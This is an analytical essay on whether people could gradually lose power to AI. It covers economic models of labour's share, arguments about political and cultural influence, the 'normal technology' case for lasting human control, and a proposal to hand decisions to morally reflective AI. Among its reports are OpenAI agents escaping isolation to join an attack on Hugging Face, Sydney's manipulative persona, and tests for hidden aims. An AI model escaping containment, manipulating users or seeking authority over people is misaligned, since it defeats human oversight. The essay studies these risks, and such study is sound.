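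The value of compute does not fall towards zero as it becomes plentiful, because machines can expand every kind of work together. So wages level off while output keeps growing, and labour's share of income, αL/(Q + αL), tends to zero.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22 operations a second. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain uses, the world's AI compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 800,000-fold, or double 13 to 20 times, to match eight billion people. Labour's share would then be a half. The brain is only a crude guide, since software may do a job with far less compute.

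*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also argues that labour's share of income could stay well above zero. Some physical tasks, such as handling objects, are much harder for machines than mathematics. If those tasks need more compute than the economy can spare, people will keep doing them. The note describes Restrepo as assuming that all work takes the same amount of compute to automate, but in his model that amount, α, already differs between tasks. The note actually disagrees with his premises that compute grows without limit and that every task can be automated with a finite amount of it. If either premise is false, people keep some bargaining power.

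Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before machines could do the work. A group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much. This protects workers as a group, but someone whose skill was scarce because machines could not copy it takes a pay cut when they can. The proof also assumes that only compute and skill are scarce. A zone without AI would need land and energy as well, and would have to bid for them against the machine economy. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

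Kulveit and colleagues are less confident. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period before land, energy or some other basic resource runs short.

The transition to that point may also be hard on workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages rise early in automation because the economy becomes more productive, then fall once machines displace enough labour. In the most aggressive scenario, full automation arrives within five years and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh also find that slower automation could bring workers significant gains but forgo a growing fraction of output.

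Restrepo's equation also supports the argument about power because it implies that strikes would do less damage. Today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. Once machines can do everything, output is the sum of what people and compute each produce, so a strike would reduce output by no more than the strikers' wages. If all 100 accountants in the example above walked out, output would fall by 1%.

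### From wages to political power

If workers lose economic power, they could also lose political power, because the government would rely less on taxing their wages. Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, pays $60 billion of it in wages and taxes all income at 30%. The government collects $30 billion, of which $18 billion comes from wages. Companies then give most new work to AI, and output rises to $300 billion while wages stay at $60 billion. The government now collects $90 billion, but still only $18 billion from wages, so the share of revenue that comes from wages has fallen from three fifths to one fifth.

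Nobody is poorer at this point, and the treasury is much richer. But a finance minister who used to need educated, healthy and reasonably contented workers now mainly needs the companies that run the machines. She can cut spending on universities with hardly any harm to the economy, and a general strike would put a fifth of her revenue at risk rather than most of it.

People might then ask the state to share out the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve an economic problem but create a political one. Citizens have leverage over the government because they fund it. If they lived on government payments instead, the government would gain leverage over them, since it could raise or cut the payments or attach conditions to them. Duvenaud adds that people without jobs would have the time and a strong reason to campaign for larger payments to their own group. This would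 make politics less stable and give governments another reason to limit the public's power.

People who have lost their economic leverage can still refuse to obey, but the power to refuse also depends on being needed. Police officers and soldiers sometimes reject orders, and governments avoid angering the population they recruit from. Duvenaud gives the example of someone announcing on the radio that he is the new president. Today, officials can phone soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. With an automated army, power might belong to whoever had administrator access, and outsiders could not easily tell who that was.

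The weakest part of this argument is the link between being needed and having rights. Kulveit and colleagues rely on historians and political scientists who explain public education and wider voting rights by the state's need for workers, taxes and soldiers. They also mention oil states, whose governments depend less on taxpayers. But people also won rights through religious, moral and political movements, and a right can outlast the conditions that produced it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court their votes. The argument shows that a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Whether it would ignore them depends on who governs and what else restrains them.

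### Culture and the spread of losses

Culture has also needed people to produce it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that compete for human hosts. Harmful beliefs could spread, but those that destroyed the people who held them usually disappeared with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. If AI systems write, select and discuss most of what circulates, ideas that harm people could still flourish among machines.

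Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the data used to train later models. People have since been able to produce similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that AI can add something lasting to culture. Because it spread in large part through human curiosity, it doesn't show that culture can continue without a human audience.

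Human culture could lose influence without declining in quality. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Kulveit and colleagues think all human culture could end up in a similar position, lively but with little influence over the future.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can do harm as easily as good, so a strong state might not protect workers and a healthy culture might not restrain the state. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same to weaken limits on replacing staff, then spend part of the extra profit on more lobbying. Attempts to protect one part of society can also create problems in another. A state with the power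 to keep harmful AI content out of public life could use that power to control what citizens say, and a state that follows public opinion more closely is easier to manipulate through culture.

But by the same reasoning, a gain for people in one area could help them in the others. For instance, voters could tax AI profits to fund independent journalism. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also need to show that the pressure to replace people is stronger than the resistance in all three areas. They give reasons to expect this but don't estimate the strength of either force. Duvenaud himself says that AI will help people see what is happening and act together, and that it is unclear which side will win in the long run.

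### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Duvenaud thinks people could lose control even if engineers solve alignment and every AI system faithfully pursues its user's aims. He argues that many bad outcomes come from competition between users, not from AI failing to do what users want. His example is online video. Many viewers regret the time they spend on short, sensational clips, and many producers would rather make something better, but a producer who does so loses viewers. Aligned AI would help each producer make more effective clips, which would leave the audience worse off even though every system did what its user wanted.

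An aligned AI could warn people how a new law would weaken their rights, suggest how to vote and help them organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might fail. First, a warning does not solve a problem that requires everyone to act together, as when people see a world war coming and still cannot prevent it. Second, governments and companies may refuse to let the public have fully loyal AI. An assistant that could organise a highly effective protest would threaten those in power, so they might keep the best systems for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions".

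The comparison with past wars may be too pessimistic. Governments have often failed to agree because neither side could trust the other to keep its word. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, suggested rival groups might jointly inspect an AI system and let it enforce their agreement. Duvenaud accepts that coordination could become much easier, but he fears people may have lost most of their influence by then. If he is right about the timing, the agreements would serve whoever held power when coordination became possible.

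### Would people still own the machines?

People could stop working and keep their power if they owned the AI systems that did the work. The law does not let AI systems own property, so the profits from their work go to human owners. Humanity could live on that work, much as a landed aristocracy lived on the work of others.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) that real aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries they were minor figures at best, even in countries that had no political revolution.

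Landowners understood farms but could not judge the value of a factory or a railway. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they did not need much of the landowners' money. A landowner who bought a share of every established company would still have missed much of the growth, because it came from new ones. Millidge expects AI to create new forms of wealth that today's investors will find just as hard to understand.

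He also argues that if the old owners capture less than all the new wealth in each round of growth, their share of the total keeps shrinking. By his calculation, owners who keep 99% each time are down to about half after 69 rounds, and owners who keep 50% are down to about 3% after five. Faster growth shortens the rounds. Owners could lose real authority even earlier, since managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know more still.

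Some readers of Millidge's post replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this average counts only the families that survived. Neither side had figures on what happened to the typical noble family.

A more serious difficulty for Millidge's argument is that the industrialists had aims of their own. One reader asked what would have happened if the aristocrats had had their own share of industrialists and workers, wholly devoted to making the aristocrats richer. Owners of perfectly loyal AI would be in that position, and it wouldn't matter much that the AI understood their businesses better than they did.

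The wealth that landowners lost also went to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose out in the same way, its wealth would have to go to AI systems that could keep and invest it for their own purposes. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct reason to build such systems, but he thinks some will probably emerge in the long run through accidents, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. Wiblin suggested that machines more capable and charismatic than people will eventually gain property rights, and Duvenaud agreed. Both predictions are plausible, but the history of the aristocracy does not support them, and is better evidence that a small group of new owners would leave most people behind.

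People can also lose what they own through ordinary laws. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push some older people out of large family homes. If machines could put land to much more valuable use, a low-income household might be unable to pay the tax on it. But he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share of the profits forever. Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now and to keep political power for longer than economic power. Some of his readers think a peaceful transfer of power to AI would be acceptable.

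### Would voters act in time?

Voters have strong powers at the start of this process, and they would notice job losses. They could tax AI, require human approval of important decisions or limit what machines may own. The campaigns against nuclear power show that the public can block a valuable technology for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why voters might not do this. Crime might fall, public services improve and incomes rise, which would make people's loss of influence harder to notice. Politicians might still make the decisions but come to rely on AI to advise them on a law, draft it and explain it. And a country that held back might fall behind others, so that the strongest economies would be in states where people had the least power. For that reason, they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

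The speed of the change therefore matters. Restrepo compares two transitions. If compute is scarce, companies automate work gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting only for better software, each breakthrough can remove a whole category of jobs at once. Sudden losses would hurt more than gradual ones, but they would be harder to ignore and would give voters a clear reason to act while the economy still needed many of them as workers.

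*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair objection to any claim that the process is inevitable, because people would keep much of their leverage if public anger, a shortage of paying customers or a treaty halted progress while companies still needed staff. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* does not claim that the process is inevitable, and it says people can still intervene.

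### Is the claim too vague to test?

"Disempowerment" can mean anything from a slight loss of influence to complete helplessness, and critics object that no evidence could refute a claim this vague. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), though sympathetic to the idea, says that it still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

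Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040. Events can prove that timetable wrong, but the quoted passage does not explain how he arrived at 50%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which people are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Ordinary delegation doesn't meet this definition, because people who let someone else decide can still change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. The benefit agency described earlier would meet it only if the agency both approved whatever its system proposed and could no longer retrain officers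 or replace the system. Applying the definition to a whole civilisation still requires judging which forms of influence matter, and whose.

Attempts to measure this shift have started with narrower questions. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, calculated as a weighted average of four quantities: how much widely consumed work people create, how many decisions about distribution they make, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture. The index could track change within a country, but each country would choose its own weights, so two countries with identical data could get different scores. A low score would also not show whether people could recover their influence if they wanted to.

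*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how individuals use AI models. It is concerned with conversations that distort someone's view of reality or lead them to value judgements that are not really their own, and does not treat following a model's advice as harmful in itself. Competition again connects this to society as a whole. If teams of people and AI express values that people alone would not, but win work because they are more efficient, important decisions could drift away from what people want. Even a precise count of such conversations would not show that this drift was under way, because that also depends on which teams win.

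Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output, the money that AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. These figures would mainly show how much work and authority people had handed over. A good test also has to show what happened to their influence afterwards. Each step in the argument predicts something different:

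| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes human labour unimportant | Labour's share of income falls far below 60% while output grows quickly | The share holds up even after machines can do most jobs |
| Competition punishes restraint | Companies and countries that keep human control steadily lose ground | They keep up for many years |
| People lose influence when institutions stop needing them | Governments increasingly ignore votes and protests as taxes on wages matter less | People who live on public payments still get the policies they vote for |
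| Losses in one area cause losses in others | AI companies use their profits to weaken limits on AI, and the weaker limits raise their profits | Voters impose taxes and limits that last |
| The loss is permanent | Attempts to take decisions back from AI fail or cost too much | People regularly take decisions back |

High wages would not refute the argument, because Restrepo and Kulveit et al. both accept that people could become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. A falling labour share would not confirm it either, because companies can gain at workers' expense for other reasons, such as weak competition, and citizens may keep control of the state after they stop working.

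The claim that the shift would be permanent is the hardest to test, because conclusive evidence would come too late to act on. Small reversals can provide earlier evidence. A government could require an agency to decide one month's claims each year without its AI system, and to record how long the work took and how many mistakes the officers made. If the results got worse each year, the agency would be losing its ability to take the decisions back, even if the law still allowed it to.

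## The argument that people will go on governing

Competition can move power to machines only as fast as organisations learn to work without people, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known case for lasting human control. They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

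Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, and they mean this as a description of AI today, a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast depends partly on people following the recommendation, because ignoring it could bring about the future that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely.

### Why capable machines spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new AI methods, the products that use them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. Narayanan used software as an example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026. Models improve quickly. Companies then turn them into coding agents, and early users gradually learn to work with these. The slowest stage is adaptation, when organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology. He thinks this stage has hardly begun, even among programmers.

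His precedent is the electric factory. A single steam engine used to drive every machine in a factory through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, with disappointing results. The large gains came about 40 years later, after factories had supplied power wherever it was needed and reorganised around the assembly line. The change also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws.

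People may also have access to a technology without using it. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one was released. They also cited a survey in which a majority of American doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

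Even enthusiastic users may gain less than they expect, because AI speeds up only part of a job. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divided software engineering into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone has checked and will answer for. If each part takes ten days and AI writes the code ten times faster, the project still takes 21 days instead of 30, and even instant coding would only reduce that to 20. Narayanan reports that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

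Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A benefit agency could let the first agent settle the claims it always gets right, but would need an officer to check everything the second one did. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes decisions. Most important government decisions are high-stakes, so on this view a general-purpose system should not yet make them alone.

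### Control without equal intelligence

Narayanan expects mental work to become like operating a crane, where a person decides what to lift and where to put it, and a machine far stronger than any person does the lifting. Much of a person's job would then be specifying what an AI system should do, checking the result and stopping the system if necessary. He also compares this to the change from rowing boats to large ships, whose crews include many specialists in steering and navigation but no rowers.

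On this view, supervisors don't have to be as intelligent as the system. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard. They draw on ordinary computer security, where a program gets only the access it needs. The benefit agency could let its system read files and draft letters but give it no access to the payment system. A badly aligned system could still write unfair refusals, but it couldn't make payments.

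But a crane operator can see where the load is, whereas the officers in the benefit agency often couldn't judge the drafts they approved.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI system could become so superior that human judgement would be worthless. Chaos limits how well anyone can predict the weather a year ahead, and they suspect that many tasks have similar limits, some of which people have nearly reached. They add that human ability depends mainly on learning and tools. A visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, though our brains are no better than his. They see AI as another tool that makes people more capable.

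Scott Alexander disputes this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that evolution never selected people for skills such as making the most accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they were comparing AI with trained people who have good tools, rather than with unaided people. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't settle whether those people would keep contributing anything. A forecaster who improves an AI system's predictions today might make them worse once the system is good enough.

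### Someone to answer for the decision

People may want a human decision-maker even when a machine would decide better. A claimant who loses her benefit can complain to a minister, and voters can remove the minister, but they can't punish an AI system in a way that satisfies them. Companies also need someone to blame, as Mounk remarked to Narayanan. A manager who can lose her job over an outage has a strong reason to check what the machine is doing.

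The law strengthens this demand. The American Constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows only natural persons on a company's board. Courts also hold people and companies liable for what their machines do. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as overlapping safeguards against careless use of AI by doctors.

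Liability could eventually favor deferring to AI over relying on human judgment. If an AI system made far fewer diagnostic errors than doctors, a hospital might be held liable for ignoring it. The hospital could then easily meet the demand for a responsible person by having a doctor sign whatever the system recommends.

Some laws restrict automated decisions directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of disability benefit would count as such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

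The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole by ruling that a credit agency's automatically calculated score already counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court thus gave some weight to where the real authority lay, as well as to who signed.

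The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Companies that supply high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims or rank job applicants, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace their final decision. These oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

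In 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone when they decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar rule in October 2025.

These laws are good evidence that voters and legislators want people to remain involved, and they can stop an employer from openly letting a machine decide whom to dismiss. They are weaker evidence that people will remain involved in the long run. The European postponement shows how easily governments can put off such duties when companies find them burdensome. Narayanan says that rules which now prohibit productive uses of AI often exist for good reasons, but will have to change before society can benefit fully. He therefore expects the legal barriers that keep decisions with people today to weaken over the coming decades.

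### How far adoption has gone

According to the US Census Bureau, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. Adoption will probably be faster than that, because new technologies often spread fastest midway through their adoption. But the share also overstates how much firms rely on AI, since a firm whose staff use it for a few routine tasks counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

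Large companies are moving faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This roughly fits the history of electric factories, where widespread purchases came well before the big gains.

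However, a company's profits are a poor measure of how much authority it has given AI agents. It can let agents approve invoices or answer complaints for years without earning more. McKinsey's figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the economic benefits arrive slowly, but give less support to the idea that delegation must be slow too.

Capabilities have advanced much faster than any of these numbers. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A 50% success rate is also low for an office that settles benefit claims.

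The contrast doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who said all along that impacts would be slow even if capabilities advanced rapidly. For the same reason, they told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

### Which expectations have held

Kapoor and Narayanan's economic forecast has done well so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal, and they report that he agreed with them about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. Narayanan adds that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown while they have taken up AI enthusiastically. These cases show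 that using AI for part of a job need not eliminate the job, but they aren't evidence of what happens once AI can do all of it.

The forecast that AI would struggle with open-ended work has also held, though the evidence is thin. In two case studies, Narayanan's group and its partners gave agents research problems that human teams had solved, but whose solutions were not yet published. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of findings. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists the results, published in August 2026, as early evidence that agents can't yet do such research.

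Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has fared worse. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating is not necessarily against the donor's interests, so this is not an exact test, but it makes the prediction much harder to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about forecasting elections and other political events, which is difficult to check because they allow the human teams to use simple automated tools and expect AI to improve those teams as well.

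Narayanan and Kapoor also seem too confident about control. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in which they were supposed to be isolated, according to METR's investigation. OpenAI later contained the agents, and better computer security might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI is one of the companies with the most expertise, and it still failed to apply ordinary precautions successfully. This suggests that control is harder in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor implied.

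They have changed their emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to it, and admitted in a footnote that their thesis would be more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab and describing his framework as correct unless this or a similar break with the past occurred. He still doubts that it would quickly transform society, because it might mainly improve things that are easy to measure, such as speed. A new medicine would also still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

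They have also become more explicit about where slow adoption offers no protection. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can misuse AI without the reorganisation that slows its adoption by companies. They want governments to build resilience, for example by helping hospitals find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose broad restrictions on which models companies may release, because they think rivals would soon catch up and the restrictions would gain a few months at most. But they concede that resilience requires many public bodies to work well together, and that the American government is not good at this.

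### A later date or a different destination

Critics can accept that AI will spread slowly and still expect it to end up in charge. *AI is not normal technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that this is the wrong question. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as describing gradual progress, over a few decades, to systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and argues that nobody should call this normal.

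Mounk put the point to Narayanan using the example of companies. Existing firms need people to make judgements and take the blame, and they find it hard to reorganise. New firms could build themselves around AI from the start and need far fewer people. Investors might prefer the new firms because they could work faster. In the earlier example, once AI writes code instantly, the project still takes 20 days, all of them human work. A firm that let AI do half of that work as well could finish in ten days, while a competitor that kept people in charge of all of it would still need 20.

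Narayanan and Kapoor reply that institutions will adapt as AI advances. Benefits and harms arise when organisations deploy AI, so companies, professions and legislatures will have many chances to decide what it may do. They describe a world in which AI is already far more advanced than today, and don't claim to know what comes after it. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. People who have spent decades supervising advanced AI will be better placed than people today to decide what should come next.

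They also deny that the future the critics expect is inevitable. Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be "already dystopian", even if the systems were aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He wants laws and political campaigns to prevent it. In effect, he favours delaying indefinitely the transfer of authority to AI, while opposing most attempts to delay its capabilities.

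The reply is convincing about the value of time. If adoption takes 30 years, voters will have several elections, and courts thousands of cases, in which to correct early mistakes before AI could hold most real authority. The reply is less convincing about how institutions will adapt. Factory owners adapted to electricity by rearranging buildings, jobs and working hours around the machines. Companies and ministries could adapt to AI similarly, by removing the human steps that slow it down.

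Narayanan says that a good outcome will take hard work and is not guaranteed. He differs most from Kulveit and colleagues on how strong the competitive pressure is and how much time remains. If Narayanan is right about the time, people have decades to resist the pressure through ordinary politics, but they must still resist it in each ministry and company that could save money by giving in.

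## The argument for handing power to AI on purpose

Matthew Adelstein, who writes on ethics and animal welfare under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, wants something close to the future that Narayanan calls dystopian. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, he argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, perhaps by giving AI systems economic and political rights. He thinks the main danger is handing power to the wrong kind of AI.

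He discusses whether to hand over power without specifying when. But he warns that short-term efforts to prevent a handover make it less likely ever to happen. He is therefore wary of attempts to keep AI out of government decisions, though not of limits on profit-maximising AI in private companies.

### Virtue, competence and speed

Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons for a handover, the first being that AI could be more virtuous than people. Developers can train AI with moral aims in mind, whereas human character was shaped by evolution, which is not guided by morality, so he sees no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate AI could become. He thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people, though he grants that a sceptic might consider the friendliness a facade. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would govern, because companies train models to be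 pleasant to customers, and a model in conversation has no power over a user who can leave at any time.

The second reason is competence. Superintelligence would bring hard decisions, such as how to share out resources in space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop small groups from threatening a whole civilisation. An AI system that outperformed every expert would judge the facts better than any cabinet. That is a good reason for ministers to take its advice, but they could do so and still make the decisions themselves.

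The third reason, speed, fills part of this gap. If events move faster than people can think, a minister has no time to weigh the advice. But only some decisions are that urgent. A state could let AI block a cyberattack within a second and still spend a year debating inheritance law. Speed is therefore a better argument for handing over particular powers, with a review afterwards, than for handing over most of government.

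### Why he wants AI that revises its values

Bentham's Bulldog would hand power to AI that studies moral questions and sometimes changes its priorities as a result, rather than to AI that enforces the moral views of the 2020s. Nearly every past society committed what people now see as grave wrongs, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He suggests we may be making such a mistake about the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered.

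He thinks an enormous amount depends on getting the answers right, and illustrates this with population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories count only the welfare above some threshold c, so a life below it makes the world worse:

total value = Σ wᵢ

critical-level value = Σ (wᵢ − c)

Here wᵢ is the welfare of person i. Suppose one future has a billion people at welfare 80 and another has 100 billion people at welfare 2. Under totalism, they score 80 billion and 200 billion, so the crowded future is better. With a threshold of 5, the first scores 75 billion and the crowded one scores minus 300 billion. An AI system that acted on the wrong view across the galaxy would lose almost everything of value, or do great harm.

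If there are no moral facts to find, Bentham's Bulldog would have AI act like a parliament of the views people would hold after careful reflection. If half of people would end up as totalists, totalists would get half the seats. He guesses that this compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a future not guided by moral argument would achieve less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. These guesses rely heavily on what happens in distant space, so someone who mainly cares about good lives and fair institutions on Earth would see a much smaller gap between these futures.

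Many people would dislike what a morally reflective AI system told them to do. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change dramatically over long periods anyway, unless somebody locks them in, so the only choice is whether careful reasoning guides the change. But people can also care about who changes their values. Citizens who argue their way to a new view of animals change their own values, which is different from living under a government that reached the view for them.

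He also compares moral advice to a warning about poison. Someone who would refuse a drink if she knew what was in it has a reason to refuse it now, because she already wants to live and is wrong only about the drink. But moral reflection might change what she wants, and then she would need a further reason to defer to the person she would become. Bentham's Bulldog thinks moral truth would supply that reason, because in his view a true moral claim is one that people ought to care about.

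### Six conditions before a handover

Bentham's Bulldog would delay the handover of most critical decisions until AI met six conditions. He suggests how to check alignment and philosophical aptitude, and asks for trials in practice. Developers would have to devise checks for the rest, perhaps along these lines:

| Condition | What AI would have to show | Possible check | What people can check now |
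|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No hidden aims | Give it chances to misbehave when much is at stake; study its internal workings | They can find failures but cannot rule them out |
| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, and some views that people don't hold | Ask professional philosophers to judge it; build philosophy benchmarks | How it compares with students and philosophers |
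| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values | See whether good arguments move it and mere pressure does not | Its behaviour in conversation, but not over decades |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Offer the same choice in many wordings and during long tasks | A good deal; current models fall short |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and immense superiority before it takes most of them | Compare its decisions with those of experts | Its skill at particular tasks, but not at running a state |
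| Testing | Success at low-stakes decisions, then a period of advising on high-stakes ones | Let it run a company | Trials can start now |

The disability benefit agency could begin such a trial now. Its system could decide a year's claims in parallel with the officers, without sending any letters, and judges could then compare a sample of both sets of decisions. A good result would be useful evidence about benefit claims but much weaker evidence about how the system would behave with an army, because a system with hidden aims would have good reason to act well until the stakes were high. Bentham's Bulldog therefore asks for evidence from important situations in which the system would gain from misbehaving. Such tests can themselves be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

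Philosophical aptitude is the hardest condition to verify. In his follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives his impression that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. He puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI didn't find them, he expects it would come closer than people do.

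One of his proposals is a ladder in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to train better systems. Those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for a podcast by Forethought in September 2026, doubted that it would work as well as it needs to. Small errors could add up. If each round had a 5% chance of rewarding arguments that were persuasive but wrong, there would be about a 40% chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds.

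Carl Shulman proposes another plan, in which developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask those systems about ethics. As Bentham's Bulldog admits, success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which a forecasting contest would not reveal. He would trust the answers more if several methods agreed. But systems trained on the same human writing could agree because they had learned the same mistake.

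*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives a more modest reason to want AI that is good at philosophy. It argues that AI will often have to extend human concepts to new situations, and that philosophy is central to how people do this. Suppose a law grants benefits to anyone "unable to work". If machines did most jobs, an AI system deciding claims would have to work out what that phrase now meant, and past cases would not settle it.

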